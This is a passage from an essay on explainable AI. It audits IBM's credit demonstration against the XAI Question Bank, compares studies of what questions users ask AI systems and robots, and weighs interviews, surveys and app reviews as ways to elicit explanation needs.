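| Automation | Whether the system generates explanations itself, helps people to construct them, or leaves them to do it by hand |

A supplementary checklist breaks down the two global questions, "How" and "How well". To answer "How", an explanation must describe the system's structure and process. For "How well", it must cover the system's performance, risks and limitations, such as a loan system being suitable only for applicants with a salary. If the system learned from data, the auditor also looks for the data's source and size, and how the developers selected and cleaned it.

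Reliability is the hardest part to establish. If the explanation comes directly from the component that made the decision, or from a log of what it did, the auditor can be fairly confident in it. If it comes from a separate model that imitates that component, someone has to test whether the two agree. One test is to find two situations in which the system behaves differently and ask for an explanation of one of them. If the explanation contains only facts that are true of both situations, it can't be the full reason.

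The item on how far an explanation generalises is also useful. It would have revealed the problem in the study by Xuan and colleagues, where all nine participants assumed that one applicant's curves applied to everyone.

Winikoff and colleagues applied the form to six systems. ChatGPT, which they asked for travel suggestions, did better than they expected. It gave many types of explanation, so it would look very good if judged only by the types of question it answers. However, they found no information on any steps to make those explanations match its actual reasons. Developers could use a mobile service robot's log to answer a broad range of questions truthfully, but they had to extract the answers by hand. A system that generates medical images came with information on how it works and how well, but it could give only a confidence level for any single image.

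The other three systems worked in simulated rescue missions, games and taxi scheduling, and scoring two of them required interpretation. One accepted questions such as "When do the agents do this?", which matches nothing on the scoresheet. Winikoff and colleagues placed it under "how to be", because both concern the conditions that lead to some behaviour. The taxi system had several modules, one with reliable explanations and another with none, so a single mark for the whole system would have been misleading. Winikoff and colleagues recommend noting which part of a system each answer applies to. At the time of publication only they had used the scoresheet, so it is unclear whether other auditors would fill it in the same way.

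### IBM's credit approval demonstration

IBM built a credit approval demonstration for AI Explainability 360, its open-source toolkit of explanation methods. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the demonstration, which offers different explanations to data scientists, loan officers and bank customers. The customer's version uses CEM. The demonstration is a teaching example, not a bank's product, but it is a good subject for an audit because its details are public.

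In the credit tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a small neural network turned down a homeowner, applicant 1272, for a line of credit. CEM searched for a similar profile that the network would approve, changing as few values as possible by as little as possible. It found one with three changes. The applicant's score on a combined risk measure would rise from 65 to 81, the average age of their credit accounts from 52 to 66 months, and the number of satisfactory accounts from 17 to a little over 21.

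The audit below uses one question from each of the nine categories, reworded for a refused applicant. The "customer" column counts only what the applicant would see. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021), which tests an automatic explainability score on the same system, describes this as a short introduction, the decision, and CEM's list of factors to change. The last column counts anything in the tutorial, including the parts for data scientists and loan officers.

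| Category | Reworded question | Customer's explanation | Whole tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Where did the training data come from? | Not answered | Answered: real homeowners' applications, in a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO |
| Output | What does my result mean? | Partly: a refusal, but not what the network predicted | Answered: it predicted a payment at least 90 days late within two years |
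| Performance | How often is the system wrong? | Not answered | Answered: in about 28% of test cases |
| How (global) | What makes applications succeed or fail in general? | Not answered | Partly: clear rules, but from other models |
| Why | Why did the system refuse me? | Partly: only factors that a higher value would improve | Answered: also similar past applicants with the same result |
| Why not | Why did it not approve me? | Answered: three values were too low | Answered: the same |
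| What if | What if I paid off half my card debt? | Not answered | Partly: a curve for card debt, but from another model |
| How to be that | What would have to change for approval? | Partly: three targets, impossible together | Partly: the same |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | Not answered | Partly: only for an approved applicant |
| Total | | 1 answered, 3 partly, 5 not | 5 answered, 4 partly, 0 not |

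An auditor who never specified the audience could truthfully report from the last column that no question went unanswered, even though the refused applicant would still know almost nothing about the system. Choosing another question from the same category can also change a mark. For example, "What features does the system consider?" is also a How (global) question, but an auditor would mark it fully answered because the tutorial has a table of all 23 features.

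The customer's explanation scores low partly because of its purpose. In slides from the same year, IBM (2019) lists two questions for loan applicants: why the bank denied the loan and how they can get approval. If the audit used only those two questions, the customer's explanation would partly answer both.

"How to be that" is marked only "partly" answered, even though it is the question CEM suits best. The network approved the altered profile, but the profile is impossible. It has more than 21 satisfactory accounts out of a total of 19, because CEM raised the first number and left the second alone. A real applicant would need to open at least three new accounts to reach 22, and these would lower the average account age, which is also supposed to rise. A more lenient auditor might accept the three targets as an answer, which would make the customer's tally two answered, two partly and five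 not.

The method also rules out some of the most practical advice, because in this mode CEM only increases values. Applicant 1272 had card and similar debts at 57% of the credit limit and five recent credit inquiries (checks of the applicant's credit file). The tutorial's data table lists higher values of both as worse. Paying down a card would therefore be an obvious step, but the explanation could never include it because it would lower a value.

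Even the advice that appears is hard to follow. The risk score combines other markers, and the explanation gives no instructions for raising it. The tutorial describes the 66 months in one place as the average length of a credit history and in another as the time the loan application has been "on file". An applicant who read only the second description might think they had to leave the application with the bank for five and a half years.

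Sovrano and Vitali wrote a quiz of seven questions that a customer might want answered. The customer page answers two of them: what the system decided and what process the bank used. It doesn't explain what an inquiry is, which type of inquiry affects the score, or how an account becomes delinquent. It also doesn't give an example of a "hard" inquiry or mention known problems with the technology. Only the last gap fits one of the nine categories, Performance. The other four concern how credit works, so a bank could answer all nine questions in the table perfectly and still leave those four unanswered.

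### Deciding what to fix

Teams can rarely close every gap at once. Liao and colleagues suggest that a team choose which questions to tackle by voting on a grid, with value to users on one axis and feasibility on the other. They warn that judging feasibility takes some expertise in explanation methods.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, distinguish three ways to remedy a gap: replying to the user directly, adding an explanation inside the product, and changing the system so that the need doesn't arise. The credit demonstration has gaps suited to each. Staff could explain to applicant 1272 which of their debts to pay down first. The page should define "hard inquiry". Sovrano and Vitali built a version that connects the page to 58 web documents, mostly from a FICO consumer site, so users can reach the answers to all five missing quiz questions in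 one step.

For How (global), the best remedy may be to change the system. The tutorial includes a model made of simple weighted rules that a data scientist can read directly. It was right in 72.6% of test cases, compared with 72.2% for the neural network, so the bank could use it to make decisions without losing accuracy. Its rules would then describe how the decisions are actually made, and the mark in the last column would rise from "partly" to "answered". The applicant would still need a version in plain words.

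Once the team has chosen a remedy, someone has to write it as a requirement that a developer can build and a tester can check. Obaidi and colleagues compiled 21 possible qualities of a good requirement, asked 20 practitioners to rate and rank them, and kept ten for a guideline. A requirement should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, structured, objective and complete, it should define its terms, and it should cover only one thing. Each quality comes with an instruction. For example, to make a requirement complete, the writer states who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result. To make it verifiable, the writer gives measurable criteria and avoids words such as "user-friendly".

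Requirements often fail on these points. One that developers in the study rated poorly called for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which part of the interface was hard, when the explanations should appear, or how to tell whether they had worked. "Help refused applicants improve their chances" would fail in the same way. A better requirement for the credit page would be "When the bank refuses an application, the refusal page shows, beside each factor to change, at least one action the applicant can take." A tester can check this by opening a sample of refusal pages and counting the actions beside each factor.

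There is little evidence for the guideline itself. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with a tool that uses a language model to draft and check the text. The average time fell from 111 seconds to 85, though some of that may be due to practice, since everyone wrote by hand first. Eighteen developers then rated the requirements and found no significant difference in quality. Since the participants used the guideline in both conditions, the study can't show whether requirements written with it are better than those written without it.

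Although the practitioners ranked correctness among the most important qualities, the guideline also leaves it out because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement meets the user's real need. For example, a bank could satisfy the sample requirement for the credit page without meeting the applicant's need, by printing "open three more accounts" beside the number of satisfactory accounts. The applicant can take that action, but it would lower the average age of their accounts.

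## Real questions that the standard sets miss

An audit like the one of IBM's credit demonstration can show only which questions in the set go unanswered. To find questions the set misses, researchers have to collect questions from people and try to match them to the set. They have rarely done this with the XAI Question Bank. When Sipos and colleagues searched the literature in 2023, they found that many papers cited it only as background, and they knew of none that had tested it directly with end users. Some later work takes the list as given. For instance, *SimXAI* (2026) describes a user study that drew its task questions from the Question Bank's categories. Such a study can show whether people get answers to those questions, but not what else they would have asked.

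### The 170 questions from designers

The earliest check came from the interviews behind the Question Bank. Before showing the 20 design practitioners any question cards, Liao and colleagues asked them to list as many questions as they could that users would ask about the AI. They also noted user questions that came up elsewhere in the conversation. Of the 170 questions collected, 124 fitted one of the nine categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 because they would not apply to AI products in general. The remaining 24 became the five new forms under "Others", which were about how a system changes over time, why it uses a certain feature or kind of data, what its terms mean, and how other people have fared with it.

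The nine categories covered 73% of the questions (124 of 170), or 84% (124 of 148) without the 22 that were set aside. The paper's one example of these, "what is the summary of the article?", does look more like a request for the product to do its job than a need for an explanation. But a question can be specific to one product and still need an explanation. A refused applicant who asks what a "hard inquiry" is needs one, even though the question would make no sense for a medical imaging system. Anyone measuring how well a list serves one product's users should keep such questions in.

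Both figures are generous because they count a question as covered if it fits a category. Some of the 124 questions matched none of the specific questions that Liao and colleagues had written, so the interviews also added new forms within the nine categories, such as the one about sample size. Coverage by question form was therefore below 73%, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 124 lacked a match, so the exact figure is unknown.

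The extended Question Bank covers all 148 questions, but only because Liao and colleagues added the ones the original lacked. The questions also came from designers at a single company, who were speaking from memory. The interviewers asked for questions "about the AI", so designers had little reason to mention users' confusion about other things, such as a menu.

### Art historians at work

In spring 2022, Sipos and colleagues watched 12 art historians use imgs.ai, a tool that searches museum collections for similar images, for about 25 minutes each. Each ran a search for their own current research and said aloud what they were thinking. The researchers did not encourage them to talk about explanations, so the needs for explanation in the transcripts arose from the work.

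Three of the researchers then labeled the transcripts with the Question Bank's 49 questions and marked any need that no question described. They identified 11 new questions, paraphrased in the table.

| Category | New questions |
|---|---|
| User interface (a new category) | What can I do with this system? What does this button or menu do? |
| How (global) | How does a setting that I can change affect the system? |
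| What if | What would the result be if I changed that setting? |
| Output | Where does this image come from? What range of images can the tool return? How many? Why did it show me these before I had searched for anything? |
| Others | How have updates affected the system? Does it learn from what I do? Who made it, and who is responsible for it? |

Six of these 11 questions belong under How (global), What if or Output, so a check that looked only at categories would wrongly count them as covered. For example, the Question Bank includes a question about the source of the training data, but an art historian who knew the answer still wouldn't know which museum holds the painting on her screen.

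Eleven may be too low, because the researchers dropped any new question that seemed relevant only to imgs.ai. It may also be slightly too high. Sipos and colleagues describe the questions about updates and about learning from the user as more specific versions of one already in the Question Bank, and a more lenient coder might have matched them to it. I think they were right to count the question about learning from the user separately, or at least that an auditor would be right to, since a user who wonders whether the tool is collecting her searches has a different worry from one who wonders how it will change.

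The paper reports that participants often asked who had made the tool, but it gives no count of statements for each question. It therefore identifies needs of these 12 people that the Question Bank missed, but doesn't show what share of their needs the bank covered.

### Questions for a household robot

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected many more questions without starting from an existing list. They recruited 100 people online and showed each of them short videos of robots doing housework and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each scenario, participants wrote questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. The researchers removed 144 entries, mostly commands phrased as questions, and sorted the remaining 1,893 into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

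The table lists the 12 categories with their closest matches in the Question Bank. Wachowiak and colleagues did not make this comparison, and several matches are loose.

| Robot category | Share | Example | Closest Question Bank category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what it did | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? | None |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you wash the dishes for me too? | Output |
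| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? | Performance |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | Why, Why not |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | Are there any foods that have expired? | None |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? | None |
| How it knew | 6.4% | How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served? | How (global) |
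| Mental state | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? | None |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | What if |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? | Why |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? | None |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How do you see the objects around you? | How (global) |

The categories with no match contain 46.5% of the questions. Some of these questions don't call for an explanation of the robot, since a person who asks about expired food wants to know about the fridge. Excluding questions about the surroundings lowers the unmatched share to about 42%. Also counting everything the robot did as "Output" would lower it to about 18%. The range is wide because the Question Bank is built around a system that produces one prediction for one case, while someone who comes home to a robot that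 has been working all afternoon first needs a record of what happened.

Why-questions, the main subject of research on explainable AI, made up less than a tenth of the total. Participants also rated how important it was for the robot to be able to answer each of their own questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, why-questions averaged 3.58, higher than only one of the other 11 categories, questions about the robot's mental state (3.53). Questions about potential issues, such as how the robot makes sure it is doing things correctly, averaged highest at 4.01, although they were among the less common. The differences are modest, but they suggest that needs shouldn't be ranked only by how often people mention them.

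These results probably understate the demand for why-questions in daily life. People tend to ask why after something surprising, but Wachowiak and colleagues took their videos from public robot demonstrations and left videos of errors for future research. A few of the written reports included a failure, such as a broken plate. Participants also had a quota of questions to fill, so they may have written some questions without wanting to know the answers.

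The mix of questions depended on what people had already seen and on their experience with robots. Questions about details of what the robot did made up 36% of those prompted by written reports but only 16% of those prompted by videos, where viewers could see most of the details. The 76 people who rated their experience as low devoted 23.3% of their questions to such details, compared with 15.7% among the 24 with more experience. The less experienced group also asked about the surroundings three times as often. The more experienced participants asked relatively more about potential issues and how the robot made decisions. Engineers who tested a question set on their colleagues could therefore easily underestimate how many factual questions a new owner would have.

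Rare questions are harder to plan for. About 14% of all questions fall into the two largest subcategories, which cover whether the robot could do some other job and whether it had carried out a particular action. But there are dozens of small subcategories. Only 17 questions were about the limits of the robot's abilities, and 16 were about the goal it had been pursuing. A team that collected 54 questions, as the hospital team did, would be more likely than not to miss a type that makes up 1% of the total. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that this long tail makes it difficult to build a robot that can answer questions reliably in every situation.

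### What people ask about generative AI

Unlike a loan applicant, who can't reword her credit history, someone using a generative model has to decide what to type, and so needs to know different things. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), 43 employees of a large technology company took part in nine workshops about AI tools that write or translate code. They imagined being a software engineer starting to work with such a tool and wrote down what they would want to know. The most common kind of question, at about 16%, was about what input the model could take or should be given, such as "How specific does the input need to be to get a good output?" Why and Why not questions, counted together, ranked seventh out of 11 categories, and What if questions ranked last.

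Sun and colleagues needed four categories that the Question Bank doesn't have. Two of them, input in this sense and control over how the model works, came from Lim and Dey's older list for context-aware software. Of the two new categories, one covered the model's limitations and the other covered its system requirements and impact, including whether engineers could use it in a closed-source project. The workshops took place when most software engineers had never used such tools, and people about to start using a tool naturally ask what it accepts and what it can do. Engineers who now work with coding agents every day might well rank Why questions higher.

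People also want to give better input to systems that aren't generative models. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. In a survey based on the Question Bank, participants were curious about nearly everything, though many said they wouldn't go to much trouble to find out. When they discussed how they actually used the app, all 20 wanted practical information. Eight wanted to see how confident the app was, six wanted to understand what it could and couldn't do, and four wanted more detailed results, such as which part of a recording contained which bird.

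Some of them also wanted to know how to take photos that the app could identify more accurately. The closest category in the Question Bank is "How to be that", which covers what would have to change to get a different prediction. A birdwatcher wants the correct prediction, whether or not it differs from the one she got, so the category doesn't quite cover her question.

Another recurring need is to know how confident a system is in a particular answer, which the Question Bank's Performance questions leave out. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026, including 250 end users of generative AI and 94 people who build it. Participants rated the importance of 13 transparency features and reported whether a tool they used had them. End users' importance rating for confidence indicators, rescaled to 0–100, was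 55 points higher than the percentage who said the feature was available. Because this gap subtracts a percentage from a rating, it is more useful for comparing features than for measuring unmet need. Still, only 28% of end users said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders.

The 13 features were a fixed list, so the survey could not reveal needs outside it. To add depth to the survey findings, Smith and colleagues ran a focus group with end users, the group that current practice served worst. Participants brainstormed freely about what they wanted from transparency, and asked for sources for what the AI told them, confidence scores, and information on where their data went and what companies used it for. One participant asked about those companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

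The art historians had asked much the same about an image search tool. Participants in *From keywords to semantics* (2025), who discussed using language models to find research data, also wanted to know where a model looks, how confident it is and who is responsible for it. They asked for its version number and release date too, which help researchers report their work. The tools and people in these studies had little in common, and none of the studies set out to confirm the others, so I would treat the source of an answer and responsibility for the system as general gaps in the Question Bank. I would add what happens to the user's own data, which also came up in the survey of everyday software by Droste and colleagues.

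What people need explained also depends on the stakes. When Smith and colleagues gave end users a simple information task, 12% chose usage limits (what the system should and shouldn't be used for) as one of the three most useful features, compared with 44% for a health question.

People may also have questions about a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a company gives it, usually out of the user's sight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) lists reasons for wanting to see the prompt, such as finding out what the AI is not allowed to do or whether its answers favour speed over accuracy. It also lists reasons for not wanting to, including "I just want the AI to work". The Question Bank predates public chatbots of this kind and has no question about system prompts.

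There is less evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), early adopters who build systems of several agents wanted clear information about what a system can and can't do. One also wanted to know what information an agent had when it made a decision. These are builders' needs, which a customer whose agent booked the wrong flight may not share. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), drawing on communication theory rather than user data, suggests that people will want to check an agent's sources and see where it was uncertain. It adds that ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps than users can review.

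The robot study may be a better guide to what ordinary users would ask. The participants who read a list of chores that a robot had finished in their absence were in much the same position as someone returning to an agent's completed work. They most often asked about the details of what the robot had done.

Explanations can raise new questions. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) analyses 358 questions that people without AI expertise asked about explanations from standard methods, such as one that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction. Many of the questions suggested that participants were unfamiliar with machine learning models or with the explanation methods. Others went beyond the explanation, such as asking what would happen if important parts of the animal in the picture were hidden. The Question Bank has a little room for follow-up questions under "Others". But many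 of them depend on the explanation a person has just read, which the writer of a general list can't know.

Records of real conversations are one place to look for unprompted questions. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) identifies 57 types of request in 1,193 conversations with chatbots. It classifies requests by what users ask the chatbot to do, so a request for an explanation could be about tax law or about the chatbot's last answer. To measure how often people ask about the system itself, someone would have to go through the conversations again.

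### Whether questions about use count

Many of the missing questions are about how to use a system, such as "What does this button do?" Sipos and colleagues call usability needs an essential part of what end users need. I think they are right under the definition of an explanation need, though a defender of the Question Bank could say that such questions are a matter for interface designers and have nothing to do with explaining AI. An art historian who doesn't know what a button does lacks knowledge about the system and wants it, and this gap may hold up her work sooner than not knowing the model's logic would.

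A practical objection to counting questions about use is that they can dominate the coverage score. They made up half of the needs in the survey by Droste and colleagues, so a question set that matched all the other needs but none of these would score 50%. If questions about use didn't count, the same set would score 100%. The remedies also differ. A clearer label can remove the need to ask about a button, but a refused applicant would still need to know why, however clear the labels were. It seems best to count questions about use but report them separately.

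It is not always possible to separate usability questions from questions about the model. For example, imgs.ai lets users choose between embeddings, the compressed descriptions it uses to compare images. "How does this embedding affect my results?" is about a menu option, but answering it requires explaining the model. The separation is harder with generative AI, because what the user types is both how they operate the system and the model's input. A coder told to leave out usability questions could reasonably discard the largest category in the study by Sun and colleagues, or keep all of it.

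## Showing people a list compared with asking them openly

Researchers found most of the questions missing from the XAI Question Bank by asking people openly, or watching them work, without showing them a list. But people asked openly often can't think of much to say. A list can help them, but it can also change what they say. In the fullest comparison of the two methods, employees of a German IT company named the explanations they needed for their personnel software. Some saw a list from the start, while others saw it only after they had spoken freely.

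### What a list does to answers

Showing people a list can remind them of needs they already had, but it can also steer their answers. For example, an interviewer asks a refused loan applicant what she wants explained, and she talks about her late payments. The interviewer then shows her a list of topics that includes privacy, and she remembers wondering who else would see her file. But if the list leaves out appeals, she may assume the interviewer isn't interested in them and keep her questions about them to herself. And if the interviewer asks whether she would like each item on the list explained, she may say yes every time.

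Deters, Droste and Schneider (2024) call this last effect a confirmation bias. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, call it the "why-not mentality", in which people accept an explanation when someone offers it because it seems to have no downside. In use, however, explanations can add to people's stress and mental load. Counting how many people say yes will therefore tend to overstate what people need.

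Open questions avoid that problem but introduce hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would want in an imagined situation and what they would want in the real one. For example, someone who has never applied for a loan might say she would want to see the whole scoring formula, but if she were refused one, she might only want to know which debt to pay off first.

One remedy is to ask about something that has already happened. Deters and colleagues had 66 people name the three pieces of software they had used most recently and report up to five explanation needs for each. To help them remember, the survey also showed them the types of need in Droste and colleagues' taxonomy, with an example of each. Asking about recent use probably reduced the hypothetical bias, but showing the list probably steered the answers somewhat.

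In an earlier study, Deters and other colleagues made explanations available at every point in a system and tracked which ones people opened. Opening an explanation is better evidence that someone needs it than answering yes when asked, because the person has to interrupt what she is doing. But someone has to write all the explanations in advance, which is impractical for a large system, and people are still choosing from a long list, so they can't open an explanation that the writers didn't think of.

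Survey researchers were dealing with both problems long before anyone studied explainable AI. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's standard book on survey questions has one chapter on open versus closed questions and another on acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. Neither kind of question gives a neutral count, because respondents to a closed question mostly stick to the choices listed, even when they can add their own, and respondents to an open question leave out things they care about but don't happen to think of.

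Open questions can also fail because people don't know what the interviewer means by an explanation. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements engineering at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, reports that participants struggled to say what they needed in interviews, brainstorming sessions and task analysis (going through a job step by step). People in different roles understood "explanation" differently. In brainstorming, participants drifted towards system properties they already knew. In task analysis, they found it hard to say where in the workflow an explanation belonged. A short introduction to what counts as an explanation might have helped, even without a list of types.

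What people are looking at can affect their questions more than how the researcher words the request. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports on 168 questions that users asked about plans made by an AI planning system. Of these, 89.9% were contrastive why-questions, which ask why the plan does one thing instead of another. People mostly asked such questions both when they could ask anything and when the researchers explicitly told them to question the plan. In the household robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, why-questions made up less than a tenth of the total. The two teams sorted questions differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A plan is a series of choices, so its readers ask about those choices, while someone who reads that a robot has cooked dinner may first want to know what it cooked.

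### The comparison at a German IT company

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) compared focus groups, interviews and an online survey among employees who used the same web-based personnel software. The list they used was the taxonomy by Droste and colleagues, which showed participants types of need with examples but left them to come up with the needs themselves. Participants were not offered particular explanations to accept or refuse, so the results are better evidence of how a list reminds or steers people than of their tendency to say yes to what it offers.

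One focus group of six people had the list from the start, and another group of six collected needs openly before seeing it. The researchers split 18 interviewees evenly between the same two versions. In these sessions, participants had three minutes to use the software and heard a brief introduction to explainability before naming any needs. The survey asked everyone openly before showing them the list. Of the 895 people who started it, 277 finished and 188 gave usable answers, so the survey results may mostly reflect the more motivated employees.

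A requirements engineer then merged statements that expressed the same need. The table shows how many distinct needs remained for each participant.

| Method | Before seeing any list | List from the start | List after an open phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 10.7 | 11.7 | 14.8 |
| Survey | 1.7 | – | 1.9 |

The first and last columns describe the same people at two points in the session. These nine interviewees named 96 distinct needs when asked openly and a total of 133 after they also saw the list, an increase of 39%. Their total was about a quarter higher than that of the nine interviewees who had the list from the start. In the survey, showing the list also added 37 needs, but from 188 people.

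The survey collected the most needs overall, 364, with a good deal of repetition. More than a fifth of the statements duplicated another, and one need came up 17 times. Yet the survey missed most of what the interviewees said. With the list second, 105 of the 133 needs from the interviews appeared in neither the survey nor the focus groups. (Statisticians can use overlaps like these to estimate how many needs every method missed.)

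The open phase of the interviews yielded 12.7 distinct needs per person-hour, counting the moderator's time, which was the highest rate in the study. Whole interviews yielded 11.5 when the list came second and 10.1 when people had it from the start. The survey yielded a little over nine, and the focus groups between 3.6 and 5.9. A company with very few hours available might therefore do best to interview more people without a list.

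### Which types of need the list brought out

The next table breaks down the distinct needs from the interviews and the survey. The researchers sorted them using an extended version of the taxonomy, which includes "Missing features" and "Business" in addition to the five main categories.

| Type of need | Interviews, before any list | Interviews, list from the start | Interviews, list second | Survey, before any list | Survey, list second |
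|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | 22 | 27 | 27 | 70 | 77 |
| Interaction | 9 | 10 | 14 | 47 | 52 |
| Missing features | 12 | 7 | 16 | 49 | 58 |
| Domain knowledge | 41 | 42 | 54 | 95 | 102 |
| Business | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Security and privacy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| User interface | 12 | 16 | 19 | 59 | 62 |

Security and privacy needs increased most in proportion. Before seeing the list, participants across all three methods named two such needs, one in a focus group and one in the survey. After they saw it, the total rose to nine, which is still very few for software that holds personnel records. Domain knowledge had the largest absolute gain, rising by 13 in the interviews.

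The gains in the interviews seem to have different causes. Interviewees raised no security and privacy needs without the list, 3 when they had it from the start, and 3 when they saw it in a second round of questioning, as one would expect if the list reminded them of the subject. For domain knowledge, the corresponding counts were 41, 42 and 54. Having the list from the start made almost no difference, so the extra needs may be due more to the second round of questioning than to the list.

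The list may have steered people away from naming needs about missing features. Interviewees who had the list from the start named seven such needs, while the others named 12 before they saw it. In the focus groups, the counts were one and four, respectively. People who begin with a list may keep to the types on it, and missing features are not one of its main headings. The numbers are small and come from different people, so they are little more than a reason to look for steering in future studies.

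### Whether the list should come second

Obaidi and colleagues recommend asking people openly what they need explained, then showing them the list. Their 2026 guideline for writing requirements repeats the finding but cites only this study for it, so it isn't a second confirmation. The advice is good, but the numbers support it less firmly than they seem to.

The figure rose from 10.7 to 14.8, but some increase was almost inevitable. The second figure includes everything the same people had already said, so it can't be lower, and it would be higher even with a useless list if they thought of anything else as the conversation continued. To isolate the effect of the list, researchers would need another group whose second phase was just as long but consisted only of the question "Is there anything else?"

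Comparing the two groups that both used the list avoids this problem, but any difference in the time they had then matters, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of times. According to its results table, collecting needs took just over 20 minutes on average in both groups, so time could not explain why the group that got the list second named 14.8 needs and the group that had it from the start named 11.7. According to its description of the method, interviews averaged 15 minutes 53 seconds with the list second and 11 minutes 53 seconds with the list from the start. The open phase alone took 11 minutes 7 seconds. With these times, people named slightly less than one need per minute whether they got the list second (0.93), had it from the start (0.98) or were in the open phase (0.96), so longer interviews would explain why the group with the list second named more needs. The paper doesn't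 explain the discrepancy between the two sets of times.

With nine people in each group, chance could also have produced the difference. The groups differed by 28 needs in total, which two or three unusually talkative interviewees could account for. The researchers ran no significance tests and did not systematically record how the interviewers behaved. The two focus groups differed in the same direction, but by only four needs, and only one of these groups had members who knew each other well.

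The count of distinct needs also depends on how strictly coders merge similar statements. If one employee asks why her leave balance is wrong and another asks how the system calculates leave, one coder would record two needs and another would record one. In this study, one engineer did most of the sorting and consulted a second only in doubtful cases. In a November 2026 paper on app reviews, three of the study's researchers point out that the engineer's reduction of the survey's 471 statements to 364 needs could not be checked against an independent grouping. A slightly looser standard in one condition than in another could create a gap of three needs per person, or hide one.

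The reported results give the number and type of needs people named, but not how much each one mattered to them, so naming more needs doesn't mean naming more important ones. A need that people think of only when prompted may be one they can easily do without, or it may be a serious one they rarely think about until something goes wrong, which seems quite likely for privacy. In the robot study, the questions people rated most important were among the less common ones.

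A better argument for showing the list second doesn't depend on these numbers. Once people have seen the list, an interviewer can't find out what they would have said without it, whereas an interviewer who starts with open questions can still show the list afterwards.

Showing interviewees a question set can inflate its measured coverage. Suppose nine interviewees name 96 needs when asked openly, and 60 of them match a question in the auditor's set, so coverage is 63%. The auditor then shows them the set, and they name 37 more needs, 35 of which match because the set suggested them. Coverage is now 95 out of 133, or 71%, although the set hasn't changed. The auditor should calculate coverage from the open phase and report the later needs separately, which are still worth collecting because they may include privacy needs that people forgot to mention.

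### Needs that people voice unprompted

Researchers can avoid both kinds of bias by studying what people say without being asked about explanations. App reviews are the easiest source to collect, but few of them express a need for explanation. Unterbusch and colleagues found such needs in 285 of 5,564 reviews, or about one in 20. The rate varied by app, from none in 100 reviews of a workout app to 15 in 100 reviews of the McDonald's app.

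About half of these reviewers (52%) needed only an explanation, such as how to do something or whether they would have to pay again on a second device. The rest also had another complaint, such as an error or an unwelcome change. An interviewer would probably hear fewer such complaints, because frustrated people are more likely to write reviews.

The rate was much higher in the later collection behind the 2026 taxonomy by Obaidi and colleagues, where 2,185 of 4,495 reviews (49%) contained a need. However, the compilers had used rules to select reviews from an initial 90,000 so that they would have enough explicit needs, implicit needs and reviews without any. The 49% therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers express a need.

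Finding a need in a review also takes judgment. In the study by Unterbusch and colleagues, pairs of readers labelled 485 reviews and agreed on 95% of them, mainly because both saw no need in most. At least one reader saw a need in 37 reviews, but both did in only 13. Nobody can settle such cases by asking the reviewer what she meant. Unterbusch and colleagues add that people who are less comfortable with technology may be less likely to write reviews. Many people affected by AI systems also have nowhere to leave a review, because systems such as a bank's scoring model aren't listed in app stores.

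Software can do some of the searching. As a baseline, Unterbusch and colleagues flagged every review that contained a question mark or the word "why". Their best classifier, a language model called BERT that they trained on labelled reviews, scored 86% on apps it had not seen, on a measure that penalises missed needs more heavily than false alarms. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025), a case study of a navigation app, describes a filter that looks for particular words and phrases, after which requirements engineers check the results. Such filters can reintroduce steering, because they find needs that people phrase in expected ways. The baseline rule would have missed the reviewer who wrote that her changing credit score "doesn't make sense", because she used neither a question mark nor "why".

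In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) automated the next step, using 58 Spotify reviews already known to contain a need for explanation. ChatGPT 3.5 summarised each review without its emotional content, then wrote a requirement for developers and an explanation for users. Eight requirements engineers compared ChatGPT's requirements with those written by four other engineers. They chose the human version 296 times and the generated one 168 times, mostly for its relevance or correctness. Fourteen users were more evenly divided over the explanations, choosing the human version 447 times and the generated one 365 times. The tool roughly halved the time needed to write requirements.

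ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so the engineers' preference is a poor guide to how well current models would do. But even a better model would have only the text of the review. If a listener writes that her playlists have been a mess since the update, she may want to know where her songs went, why Spotify changed the layout, or how to change it back. The model couldn't tell which from the review, whereas an interviewer could ask her.

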